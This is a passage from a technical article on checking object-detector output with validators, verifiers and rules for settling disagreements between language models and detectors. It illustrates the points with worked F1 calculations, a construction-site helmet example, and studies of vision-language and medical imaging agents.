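| Detector alone | 900 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| With validator, 80% of false boxes rejected | 855 | 120 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| With validator, 40% of false boxes rejected | 855 | 360 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| More precise detector alone | 900 | 47 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.924 |
| More precise detector, 80% of false boxes rejected | 855 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.917 |

The rejection rate can fall to 40% when both models mistake the same objects for helmets. For example, half of the 600 false boxes might contain yellow buckets and similar objects that the validator also accepts. If it rejects 80% of the other 300, it removes only 240 false boxes. With the more precise detector, the validator discards 45 correct boxes and 38 false ones, which lowers F1.

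To find the condition for a gain, let G be the number of real objects, T the correct boxes and N the false boxes. The validator keeps a share k of the correct boxes and rejects a share r of the false ones. F1 then changes as follows:

- Before: F1 = 2T / (T + N + G)
- After: F1 = 2kT / (kT + (1 − r)N + G)

The second is larger when k(T + N + G) > kT + (1 − r)N + G. The kT terms cancel, leaving

N / G > (1 − k) / (k + r − 1)

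as long as k + r is greater than 1. If it is not, the validator does no better than rejecting boxes at random, and F1 cannot rise. For the validator above, the right-hand side is 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.067, so it helps only if the detector returns more than 67 false boxes per 1,000 real objects. The more precise detector returns 47. If the validator rejects only 40% of false boxes, the requirement rises to 143.

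Equivalently, a validator raises F1 if the share of correct boxes among those it rejects is below half of the detector's F1. This is because half of F1 is T / (T + N + G), and removing a group of boxes raises that ratio if the share of correct boxes in the group is lower than the ratio. In the first case, 45 of the 525 rejected boxes were correct, or 9%, below the limit of 36%. With the more precise detector, 45 of 83 were correct, or 54%, above the limit of 46%.

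The rule works in reverse for a new search, which raises F1 if the share of its boxes that mark newly found objects is above half of the current F1. For example, if a search after the first validator finds 60 missing objects and adds 20 false boxes, 75% of its boxes mark newly found objects. That is above the limit of 43%, so F1 rises from 0.87 to 0.89.

A validator can look better than it is when the comparison is with the detector at its low cut-off, which nobody would use without a validator. If the detector at a higher cut-off returned 800 correct boxes and 150 false ones, its F1 would be 0.82. The good validator would still raise F1 by about five points, but the one that rejects only 40% of false boxes would give a lower F1 than raising the cut-off.

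The other is F1, which does not reflect how serious each error is. The good validator removes about 11 false alarms for every real object it loses. A site manager who considers missing one bareheaded worker as bad as 20 false alarms should leave the validator out, or tell it to reject only obvious mistakes.

### SAM 3's verifiers

Carion and colleagues built validators for both questions while labelling SAM 3's training data. People first accepted or rejected candidate masks and judged whether every instance of a phrase had a mask. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Meta's multimodal language model, on these judgements. They first used more than 200 million examples from both tasks combined, then made two specialised versions using about 10 million high-quality human labels.

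The mask verifier receives a wide view with a box around the object and an enlarged view with the mask highlighted, and picks one of five ratings. The exhaustivity verifier receives the full image with all the boxes drawn on it and picks one of six answers about whether the set of boxes is complete. The model's probability for the chosen option is a more usable score than a confidence that the model writes out as text.

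Carion and colleagues compared the verifiers with the majority vote of several annotators. The mask verifier agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time, and an individual annotator did so 75.0% of the time. On exhaustivity, the verifier agreed 81.1% of the time and an individual annotator 81.8%. The verifiers were therefore about as reliable as one trained annotator, on tasks where trained annotators often disagree.

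Adding them to SAM 3 gave these results on SA-Co/Gold:

| System | cgF1 | pmF1 | Image-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 alone | 54.0 | 65.9 | 0.82 |
| With the exhaustivity verifier | 61.2 | 70.8 | 0.86 |
| With both verifiers | 62.3 | 71.1 | 0.87 |
| Human | 72.8 | 77.0 | 0.94 |

The exhaustivity verifier produced most of the gain, without any new search. Carion and colleagues showed it each image with no boxes and took the probability that something was missing, which in that case is the probability that the object is present. They replaced SAM 3's own image-wide estimate with this probability.

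Raising that estimate can recover objects that SAM 3 found and then dropped. If a candidate helmet scores 0.60 and the image-wide estimate is 0.75, the final score is their product, 0.45, which is too low to count toward cgF1. With an estimate of 0.95, the final score becomes 0.57 and the helmet counts. This would explain why pmF1 rose by almost five points, which Carion and colleagues also attribute to better-calibrated scores.

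The mask verifier, which only removes masks, added 1.1 points on average. It added between 1.2 and 2.3 points in the four domains where pmF1 was lowest after the first step. In the three where pmF1 was already above 75, it added 0.4 points in one and lowered the score slightly in the other two. This fits the condition for a gain, since those three domains have fewer bad masks to remove. The exhaustivity verifier's gain varied more, from 1.0 point on crowded scenes to 16.9 on phrases that describe attributes.

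The verifiers were trained on judgements from people who followed similar guidelines to the test's annotators, so part of the gain may come from shared conventions about what a phrase covers. A builder with different conventions might gain less. Carion and colleagues found that, in new domains, the mask verifier usually matched human performance with no extra training, while the exhaustivity verifier needed a few thousand examples from the domain. Judging whether anything is missing seems to depend more on domain knowledge than judging a mask does.

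### Language models as filters for detector boxes

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an early form of this idea in *Visual-Linguistic Agent*. A detector such as YOLO lists its boxes and labels. A language model writes a caption for the image, reads the list as text and judges whether each label makes sense. In one example, YOLO labels the moon as an orange. The language model flags the label, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, relabels that part of the image.

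Relabelling a false detection can improve results more than removing it. If a detector labels the moon an orange, the correction only deletes a false box, because COCO has no class for the moon. Changing a dog's label from "horse" to "dog" also adds a correct box, which raises recall for the dog class.

On COCO, the system raised the AP of five detectors by 1.3 to 2.7 points. The smallest gain was for YOLO11, from 48.5 to 49.8, and the largest was for the older Faster R-CNN, from 37.4 to 40.1. The choice of language model made little difference. With the detector DINO, which scored 49.5 alone, the system scored between 51.6 and 52.1 across four language models.

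GPT-4o fixed 597 of DINO's 1,327 labelling errors on its own and 996 with CLIP as a separate classifier, but the 399 extra corrections raised AP by only half a point. These counts leave out any correct labels that the system changed to wrong ones.

*What "Not" to Detect* (2025) tested filtering on requests with negations, such as a dog that is not on a lead. Detectors often return the same box for both "on a lead" and "not on a lead". The score in the table merges overlapping boxes regardless of their labels before computing AP, so giving one dog both descriptions doesn't raise a detector's score. The filters were small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and the second detector was a Grounding DINO fine-tuned on negations.

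| Detector | Filter | AP after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | none | 36.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 3B model, one question per cropped box | 54.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 3B model, all box coordinates in one prompt | 34.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 7B model, all box coordinates in one prompt | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuned on negations | none | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuned on negations | 3B model, one question per cropped box | 58.4 |

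The small model filtered well when it was given one enlarged box at a time, but it was useless when it had to match a list of coordinates to the picture. Newer models read coordinates much better than these 2025 ones, so the second method is worth testing again. The filter added less to the fine-tuned detector, 13.9 points against 17.6, although that combination had the best score.

Asking about each box separately takes one model call per box. That is slow for an alarm at the site gate, but it hardly matters when the output is training data. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) used a filter to produce training data. It lowered Grounding DINO's cut-off until the detector reported far too many boxes, then had GPT-5-mini remove the bad ones in three steps. In one step, GPT-5-mini sees each crop with its label and judges whether the label matches the main object.

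For the helmet task, the crop should include some of the surroundings. A yellow bucket may look like a helmet in a tight crop, but a wider crop shows that there is no head underneath.

### A model checking its own boxes

The easiest validator to add is the model that produced the answer. In SAM 3 Agent, the orchestrator inspects masks that another model drew, so its check on where objects are is partly independent, but its check on what the request means is not. If it treats baseball caps as helmets when interpreting the request, it will probably approve masks of baseball caps.

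With direct prediction, the model has to judge its own coordinates. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B to box an object, look at the box drawn on the image and revise it twice. They tested it on 505 images with one target each. Keeping the best of the three boxes gave 82.0% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the original model's single attempt. But picking the best box requires knowing the correct answer, which a deployed system doesn't have.

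The practical rules all did worse than keeping the first box. Always taking the last box gave 64.0% after training on worked corrections and 73.9% after further reinforcement learning. Tripathy and Krishnan had the model rate whether each drawn box was correct and kept the one with the highest rating, which gave 72.3% and 76.2%. The ratings correlated with the boxes' actual IoU at only about 0.22. On average the model gave its boxes a 40% chance of being correct, although most were correct.

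A further test suggests why. When Tripathy and Krishnan replaced the model's own box on the image with the correct one, the mean IoU of its next answer was 0.64 instead of 0.63, so the model was hardly using the drawn box. The same problem could affect any check that shows a language model boxes drawn on an image. SAM 3's verifiers do use drawn boxes, but they were trained on millions of examples of exactly that task.

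The study covers one small model and requests for a single object, so stronger models may do better. In Hamdi's tests of outline tracing, self-correction helped Gemini 3.7 Flash but slightly hurt GPT-6 Astra, so whether it helps does not depend on model strength alone. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) also found weak self-checking in multimodal models trained by reinforcement learning, even where their reasoning had improved.

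Results on text are more encouraging. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models judged their own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time, and that their corrections fixed more than they broke. A model can recheck a written argument step by step, but it can check a bounding box only by comparing four coordinates with the image.

Asking the same model again with an altered image is also a weak check. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, gave four Qwen models seven altered versions of each image. Depending on the model, 21% to 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in nearly the same place in all seven. Using agreement between altered copies as a rough confidence score, as suggested earlier, would therefore give many wrong boxes high confidence.

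Cui and colleagues propose a check that uses the model's internal state just before it writes a box's coordinates. A linear formula, fitted to the model's own answers without labels, predicts a second box from that state. The score is 1 − IoU between the second box and the written one, so a high score marks a suspicious answer. On the three models they measured, the second box was correct 39% to 47% of the time and the written one 85% to 88%.

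The second box helped even though it was inaccurate. With a fifth of the answers sent for review, the combined score caught 61% of the boxes that were on the wrong object, compared with 51% without the second box and 31% for the model's own coordinate probabilities. The share of all errors caught barely changed, from 51.8% to 52.4%, so the method mainly shifts review from loose boxes to boxes on the wrong object. That suits a site manager, who can tolerate a loose box around the right worker. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which rules out closed models such as Gemini.

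### Separate models that make the same mistakes

Training a validator separately doesn't necessarily make it independent. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, trained a small verifier to decide whether a requested object was in the image. Its inputs were the detector's features for the chosen box and Qwen2.5-VL's internal representation of the request and image. Asking the language model for a yes or no worked better on every public test with absent objects.

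Ma and colleagues conclude that their verifier mostly detected whether Qwen's internal state already represented the object as present, so it added little new evidence. Its training may also have been too easy. The negative examples paired requests with the wrong image, where usually nothing fits the description. The false boxes it has to catch in practice often contain something close to what the user wanted.

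Different language models also tend to share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

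*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Upgrading both the orchestrator and the validator to more accurate models may therefore make their errors less independent.

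All three studies used text questions, so they did not measure how often a detector and a language model mistake the same bucket for a helmet. A detector and a language model probably share fewer errors than two language models do, because the detector learned mainly from images with labelled bounding boxes and the language model mainly from text and captioned images.

Shared errors matter most when a builder adds a second validator. In the worked example, 855 correct boxes and 120 false ones remain after the first. A second validator that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes removes 80% of the remaining false boxes and raises F1 from 0.866 to 0.885. If those false boxes are also hard for the second validator and it rejects only 40% of them, F1 falls to 0.862. Running the same prompt through a closely related model can therefore make the system slower and slightly worse.

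### Fixed rules, motion and extra detectors

Rules in ordinary code are the easiest validators to make independent of the detector, because they can use information it ignored. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire and smoke detector that raises false alarms over clouds, steam and grey surfaces. Before the final decision, rules check the detector's score and whether the detected object has a plausible size and colour and persists over time. A last rule limits repeated alarms from the same place. These rules need very little computation, but the persistence check requires video.

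*Moving Like a Human* (2026) measures how much a motion check can add to a small aerial system that finds people in video. The check tests whether each candidate moves like a person. On 4,200 frames without any people, it cut false boxes from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame at a low cut-off, and from 0.012 to 0.004 at a higher one. Raising the cut-off alone removed far more false boxes than the check did, but it also makes the system miss some people, which can't be measured on these frames.

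Extra detectors can check a language model's output and each other's. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) uses three open-vocabulary detectors to verify the objects that a language model mentions in a caption. It removes an object from the caption only if none of the three finds it, and adds a new one only if their combined confidence reaches 0.5.

The gain depends heavily on how the votes are combined. Suppose each of three detectors finds 80% of real objects and wrongly reports 30% of absent ones, and their errors are independent. Keeping an object if any detector finds it retains 99% of real objects but removes only 34% of false ones. Keeping it if at least two agree retains 90% and removes 78%. By the condition above, the first rule raises F1 with as few as 24 false objects per 1,000 real ones, while the second requires about 153. If all three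 detectors make the same errors, they do no better than a single detector, which retains 80% of real objects, removes 70% of false ones and raises F1 only above 400 false objects per 1,000 real ones.

In the helmet task, different errors call for different validators:

| Error | Validator to try first |
|---|---|
| A jacket on a pole, boxed as a person | In video, a motion rule. In a single photograph, a language model that sees a crop. |
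| A yellow bucket, boxed as a helmet | A language model that sees a wider crop. |
| A helmet under an arm, counted as worn | A rule about where the helmet lies in the person's box. |
| A worker without any box | A check of the whole picture, followed by a new search. |

### Measuring a validator on one's own images

A builder can estimate the gain before putting a validator into service, using the labelled images set aside earlier.

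1. Run the detector at the planned low cut-off and use the labels to mark each box as correct or false. Count the false boxes per 1,000 real objects.

2. Run the validator on those same boxes and compute k and r. Random background crops or requests from other images would make r look too high, because the detector's own false boxes are harder.

3. Check the condition for a gain, and compare the result with the detector alone at its best cut-off, chosen on other images.

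4. Allow for small numbers. If the validator rejects 32 of 40 false boxes, r is 0.80 with a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, and the true value could be below 0.70.

5. Look at the rejected boxes one class at a time. *INSIGHT* (2026) describes a system that maps safety equipment inside buildings, with three detectors and a question-answering model that checks the crops. In one part of the dataset, the checker's rejections included 136 fire alarm pulls and 105 fire hose cabinets. Nobody reviewed them, so the check may have removed false boxes or hidden real safety equipment.

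## Settling disagreements between the language model and its detectors

An orchestrator over-trusts a detector when it accepts a wrong result, for example by counting a jacket on a scaffold pole that the detector has mislabelled as a worker. It under-trusts the detector when it overrules a correct result, for example by leaving out a man on a roof because it mistakes him for a chimney. Both errors are also possible when a detector finds nothing, because it may have missed something or there may be nothing to find. Changes that reduce one error often increase the other, so a test has to count both.

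### Wrong results without an error message

Most detector errors appear in a well-formed list of boxes, with nothing to mark which box is false. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, called such errors silent and tested whether language models notice them. They altered a calculator's answers to 300 arithmetic problems by changing a digit, the size of the number or its sign, then gave the answers to five models of the time. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best results without a calculator.

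A one-line warning that the tool can be wrong, with an instruction to check its output, helped the models that were most easily misled. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's score rose from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%, while GPT-4's rose only from 86% to 89%.

Warnings also made some models too distrustful. Sun and colleagues added 300 correct results and asked the models only to accept or reject each result. The smaller models mostly erred by accepting wrong results when they had no warning, but they rejected many correct ones when warned. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made this worse, because a model would miscopy the equation while checking it and then reject the right answer. GPT-4 judged up to 97% of the results correctly.

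Models caught errors more easily on problems they could solve unaided. If a builder delegates localisation because the language model is poor at it, the model may therefore also struggle to catch the detector's localisation errors. However, the larger models caught most errors even on problems they had got wrong.

Sun and colleagues also tested real detector errors, using 214 images from a simulated household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to reject a detector's output if it misidentified an object that mattered to the robot's task. Their F1 scores were between 56 and 69. These scores are weak, because always giving the same verdict on an evenly split set scores 67 for that verdict. Adding a warning and the detector's confidence scores lowered F1 by 2 to 4 points in all four comparisons. They suggest that raw scores need interpretation, which may be why Sriram and colleagues' prompt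 for construction video includes instructions for handling a score of 0.70 or 0.40.

These models are now old, but silent errors are still a problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026), which injects faults into the tools of language-model agents, again found silent errors the hardest to handle. It scores noticing a fault separately from recovering from it, and includes runs without faults. A builder needs such runs to measure under-trust, because a model that always reports a fault would look perfect if every run had one.

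### How a false "not detected" changes the answer

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how far a newer model, Qwen3-VL-30B, over-trusts detector output when it can see the image itself. They chose objects that were certainly in a picture, inserted a line of text in place of a detector's output, and measured the probability the model gave to the object being visible. When the text reported a confident detection, the probability was 0.993. When it falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the probability was 0.142. Instructing the model to distrust tool outputs that contradict the image raised the latter probability only to 0.461.

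The sceptical instruction did almost no harm when the message was true, since the probability stayed at 0.991. But in that condition the tool's message matched what the model could already see, so the experiment does not measure how often a sceptical model would overrule a correct detection of something it had missed, such as a tiny head on a distant roof.

Liu and colleagues also recorded the model's answer immediately before and after ordinary tool calls. Across 15,782 calls on five benchmarks, the tool output changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In a smaller sample, they found 309 calls where the tool was wrong and the model's earlier answer was right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these (13.9%). This estimate is rough because a language model judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that judging disagreed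 on 35% of the calls.

The model's drop to 0.142 is far worse than one would expect from the 13.9% figure. A statement that the requested object is absent answers the question directly, whereas many real tool errors are irrelevant to the question. Builders should therefore be careful with the message their program writes when a detector returns nothing. "No box scored above 0.5 for 'person'" is more accurate than "no person detected", though its effect on the model's answer needs testing.

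A stronger precaution is to get the model's answer before it sees the detector's. The program asks the model how many bareheaded workers it sees and where, saves the reply, runs the detector and compares the two in code. This takes an extra call, but without it the model may drop a correct answer after seeing the detector's, and the disagreement would go unnoticed. Sun and colleagues proposed a similar two-step check for the calculator but did not test it.

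### Objects that only resemble the request

In May 2026, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, published CAFE, a test of whether segmentation models mark things that only look like the requested object. Each of its 2,146 images comes with a mask, a right name for the marked object and a misleading one. An image-editing model altered either the object or its surroundings in one of three ways:

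- It changed the surface, for example by giving a suitcase a giraffe pattern. "Suitcase" is right and "giraffe" is wrong.
- It changed the background, for example by putting a teddy bear in the snow. "Teddy bear" is right and "polar bear" is wrong.
- It changed the material, for example by turning an aeroplane into a cloud of the same shape. "Cloud" is right and "real airplane" is wrong.

People reviewed 48,423 candidate edits and kept 4.4% of them.

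Liang and colleagues then compared SAM 3 alone with an agent in which GPT-5.5 directs SAM 3. The agent has up to ten turns and the same four tools as SAM 3 Agent, including the one for reporting that nothing matches. It must query SAM 3 before reaching a verdict and inspect an enlarged view of a mask before accepting it.

The agent raised cgF1 from 38.5 to 63.3. The table separates two errors, returning a mask for a wrong name and returning none for a right one. Liang and colleagues report the share of wrong names for which each system returned a mask. The shares for right names follow from their image-level correlations. With equal numbers of right and wrong names, the correlation is (a − b) / √((a + b)(2 − a − b)), where a is the share of right names accepted and b the share of wrong ones. For SAM 3, b = 0.212 and a correlation of 0.59 give a ≈ 0.80.

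| Edit | Images | Wrong names accepted, SAM 3 | Wrong names accepted, agent | Right names accepted, SAM 3 | Right names accepted, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1,111 | 10.3% | 8.1% | 88% | 99% |
| Background | 593 | 7.9% | 12.0% | 94% | 99% |
| Material | 442 | 66.3% | 29.2% | 42% | 91% |
| All | 2,146 | 21.2% | 13.5% | 80% | 97% |

SAM 3 alone accepted the wrong name more often than the right one when the material was changed, apparently because it relied on shape.

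Judging by the derived figures, better acceptance of right names seems to have contributed more to the agent's gain than better rejection of wrong masks, which Liang and colleagues consider the main cause. The agent accepted about 370 more right names than SAM 3 and about 165 fewer wrong ones. One likely reason is that it can try another phrase when SAM 3 returns nothing, so it can overrule the detector's misses as well as its false detections.

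With changed backgrounds, the agent accepted more correct names and more incorrect ones, so it seems to have applied a looser standard and become hardly any better at telling them apart. Its instructions may be responsible, because they tell it not to report an object as absent over small discrepancies and to mark a related object if the request is slightly inaccurate. An agent following those instructions could easily mark a skateboarder in the snow when asked for a snowboarder.

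The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the agent's prompt warned that textures, surroundings and materials might have changed. The prompt also gave the example of a marble statue that is not a person, while SAM 3 received only the name.

Two published runs show the agent succeeding and failing. In the first, SAM 3 was asked for an ECG monitor and marked a desktop computer. GPT-5.5 had already written that no such monitor was visible. It then tried "patient monitor", got no masks and correctly reported that there was none. In the second, the request was for a toy tiger, but the image showed a toy bird with tiger stripes. GPT-5.5 described the bird as a tiger-like toy before calling any tool, SAM 3 marked the bird, and the enlarged view did not change the answer. GPT-5.5 and SAM 3 never disagreed in this run, so no rule for settling disagreements could have helped.

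### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a detector is right about whether a worker is wearing a helmet 95% of the time, a language model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right for 85.5% of workers, both are wrong for 0.5%, and they disagree about the remaining 14%. The detector is right and the model wrong for 9.5% of workers, so the detector is right in 9.5 / 14 = 68% of the disagreements.

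If the system always accepts the detector's answer when the two models disagree, accuracy is 95%, the same as the detector alone, and the money spent on the language model is wasted. If it always accepts the language model's answer, accuracy is 90%. If the models' errors are independent, they disagree about 14% of the workers, and a person who settles those disagreements correctly 98% of the time raises accuracy to 99.2%. But if both models are wrong about the same 3% of workers, they disagree about only 9%, and the person raises accuracy to only 96.8%.

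A fixed rule can beat 95% only if it uses something that distinguishes cases the detector gets right from cases the language model gets right. Head size might work, since the language model may be unreliable on tiny heads but better than the matching rule when a helmet is held under an arm. A builder can check by labelling a sample of disagreements and counting which was right for each type. A sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it can reliably show only large differences.

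Many systems have no step for settling disagreements between the language model and its detectors. According to *RadAgents* (2025), agents for reading chest X-rays rarely detect or resolve contradictions between their tools. Medicine is still a good field in which to compare rules for settling disagreements, because medical systems have to specify who is responsible for the answer.

### The detector has the last word

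This rule is easy to run and audit, and it prevents the language model from overriding a correct detection, but it also passes every detector error to the user. The trade-press article *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Vara received European certification for software that can report normal breast screening exams without a radiologist's review. If the software wrongly classes an exam as normal, no one else has to look at it, so the case for this rule depends on how rarely that happens.

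Detectors are sometimes more accurate than the people who would check them. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023), a model that looks for a severe lung condition on chest X-rays was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.8% for individual physicians. The study also tested having the model help the physician and having the physician help the model. Higher accuracy on one narrow question is a reason to let a detector decide that question, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would answer others.

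### The language model has the last word

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a set of tools for cancer care. The tools included the segmentation model MedSAM, models that predict mutations from tissue slides, a vision model that writes radiology reports, a calculator and several search tools. GPT-4 chose which tools to use, then retrieved passages from medical guidelines and wrote the answer.

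In one of the 20 simulated cases, Ferber and colleagues' agent had MedSAM outline a tumour on two scans, divided one area by the other and concluded that the tumour had grown 3.89-fold. An error in either outline would directly affect that figure. The researchers had no correct outlines to compare with MedSAM's, so they judged the agent's final conclusions instead.

Experts had listed 109 statements that good answers to the 20 cases should contain. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, and the agent supplied 87.2%. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required. Of 245 statements in its answers, the experts judged 223 correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful.

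The rise from 30.3% to 87.2% cannot be attributed to the detectors alone, because the agent also had guideline passages and web search. GPT-4 alone presumably worked from the written case, since reading scans was one of the tools. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the small simulated test demonstrates technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness.

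For two patients, the case notes reported one mutation status and the tool found another. The agent pointed out the contradiction, recommended a further genetic test and described treatments for the possible results. That is better than silently choosing one result, but two cases are too few to show how reliably the agent would do this.

When the language model decides, the results also depend heavily on which model is used. With the same tools, Llama 3 70B completed 39.1% of the required tool calls, while Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%. Llama sometimes invented tumour locations and passed them to the imaging tools.

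### A fixed rule has the last word

*Agent One Technical Report* (Farez, 2026) describes Agent One, a system that separates image analysis from report writing. Detection models first locate, outline or measure the findings. For chest X-rays and brain scans, fixed rules, rather than a language model, then write the report by filling in a template.

For mammograms, one system uses a multimodal language model to describe the images, and fixed safety rules determine whether the description is used. The system drafts a report only if it has classified the study as negative or benign. Any other study gets a standard text that leaves the interpretation to the radiologist, so the language model's description cannot be used to dismiss a suspicious finding. A physician must review, edit and sign every report.

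Farez tested the mammography outputs for cancer and breast density on five groups of patients that differed in country, equipment and how common cancer was. The X-ray module was compared with three radiologists on 200 studies from CheXpert, a public collection, and a separate study with several readers covered COVID-19 pneumonia. The mammography rule is best judged by the share of cancers among the studies that receive a benign draft, because the physician has to catch those errors against the system's advice.

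A rule can also decide the conclusion while the language model can still correct individual detections. *LesionAgent* (2026) describes a system that follows tumours through a patient's successive CT scans. A language model calls 3D detection models, and it can add a lesion they missed or redo a wrong outline with one click. Code then measures the lesions and applies the standard criteria. Shrinkage of 30% is a partial response, and growth of 20% and at least 5 mm is progression. If a patient's only measured lesion grows from 20 to 24 mm, that is 20% but only 4 mm, so the disease counts as stable. If the outline on the second scan is 2 mm too wide, the lesion measures 26 mm and the rule returns progression. Fixed rules make it easy to see which measurement caused the result, but they do not correct bad measurements.

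Such rules have the clearest support in exact calculation. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports an experiment in which dedicated calculators cut wrong answers to clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents. It argues that validated tools should compute while language models choose the tool and explain the result. The argument is weaker for detection, because even a working detector can be wrong, unlike a working calculator.

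On the building site, a comparable rule would let the language model add a suspected violation but never remove one that the detector and the matching rule had found. The jacket on the pole would stay on the list, so this approach suits a site where someone checks the list before acting on it.

### A person has the last word

Physicians do better on average with a detector's help. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, a 2024 study, 24 physicians read chest X-rays with and without a model's findings. With the findings, their AUC, the chance that they rate a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one, rose from 0.773 to 0.874. They found 85.6% of abnormalities instead of 75.7% and cleared slightly more of the normal cases, so they weren't just accepting more findings. These averages don't show what the physicians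 did when the model was wrong.

The person can settle a disagreement only if it appears in the report. *BioMed Harness* (2026) describes a system for cancer blood tests and other patient data that keeps each kind of evidence separate until a late stage. If two results conflict, the system checks possible causes such as different sampling times or detection limits. Conflicts it cannot resolve stay in the report with possible explanations, and a person signs the report. A site report could record disagreements in the same way, with an entry such as "helmet detected at 0.42, language model sees a bare head".

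A disagreement can also be lost when the agent reports a finding to the person as more or less certain than its source did. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) prints the standing instructions for an agent that handles radiology documents. The agent may not make a medical assessment, approve a report or sign one. It must cite the current version of a document for every clinical statement and keep the source's degree of certainty, so it cannot store a finding that "cannot be ruled out" as confirmed. It also may not treat missing evidence as evidence of the opposite. If it cannot finish a task from the documents it has, it must file a specific request for clarification, not just mention the problem in its closing text.

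Those instructions also apply well to detectors. The system should report a score of 0.42 to the site manager as a doubtful helmet, and an empty detector result as "none found at this cut-off". The main drawback of having a person settle disagreements is the time it takes. If the system photographs 10,000 workers a day and the two models disagree about 14% of them, somebody must check 1,400 pictures, which takes almost four hours at ten seconds each.

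### Records that show where an error began

Sun and colleagues list three conditions for a correct tool result: correct input, sufficient context, and a working tool. For a detector, these correspond to the query, the image it received, and the model with its cut-off. The orchestrator can still misread a correct result.

*OpenVLHarness* (2026) sorts a tool-using agent's failed runs into finer groups: the agent never called a tool that could have helped, the tool's output was wrong, the output was correct but unusable (such as a long list of raw coordinates), or the agent ignored output that was correct and clear. Other labels cover reasoning errors and faulty questions or reference answers. A language model assigns these labels, so a person should check a sample, given how often the automatic judgements in Liu and colleagues' study changed between runs.

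Some systems already keep a usable record. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026), built for chest CT, attaches a trace of its intermediate decisions and tool calls to every report. *LesionAgent* keeps its list of lesions outside the language model, and its report flags every original lesion that still has no status at a later visit, so a lesion can't drop out unnoticed.

For each photograph, a site-safety system should save:

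| Item to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The image file exactly as the detector received it | Resizing or cropping that removed a small head |
| The exact phrase, detector version and cut-off | A bad query or a changed setting |
| Every box with its score, including those below the cut-off | An object that the detector found and the program dropped |
| The text or marked image that the orchestrator received | Swapped axes, missing boxes or an unreadable list |
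| The orchestrator's answer before and after seeing the result | Over-trust or under-trust |
| The rule or person that settled a disagreement, and the outcome | A correct finding that someone or something overruled |

With these items, a reviewer can trace a wrong answer in a fixed order:

1. Compare the answer with a person's own look at the photograph. If the label or the request was ambiguous, stop there.

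2. Look for the object among the saved boxes. If it is there with a score below the cut-off, as with the man on the roof at 0.48, the cut-off caused the miss.

3. If there is no box, rerun the same detector with a phrase that has worked before. If the object now appears, the query was at fault. If not, try the full-size image, and blame the detector only if that fails too.

4. If the detector returned the right boxes, look at what reached the orchestrator. A conversion error in the program can look exactly like a misreading.

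5. If the orchestrator received correct and readable boxes, compare its two answers. An answer that was right before the detector's result and wrong afterwards points to a misreading of the result. If it was wrong both times, the model ignored good evidence.

6. Repeat the failing step several times, because language models vary between runs. If the error appears in only two runs out of ten, rewording the prompt once and seeing a correct answer proves nothing.

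These checks would not explain why the woman carrying her helmet was missed, because the error came from the matching rule, not from any of the models. The reviewer can trace the error to that rule only through the saved record of which rule settled her case.

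## Measuring whether the tools improved the answers

Correct boxes do not guarantee better answers, because the language model may already have seen what the detector found, or may misread the result. The basic check is a paired test, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without tools. The run without tools gives tool-free accuracy, and the run with tools gives tool-available accuracy, which counts every question, including those where the model calls no tool. The tools' net effect is tool-available accuracy minus tool-free accuracy.

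The runs with and without tools need the same model weights, images, temperature and grading. The evaluator should also save each run's answer to every question, because two runs that both score 60% may have solved different questions.

### Why a higher score after tool training proves little

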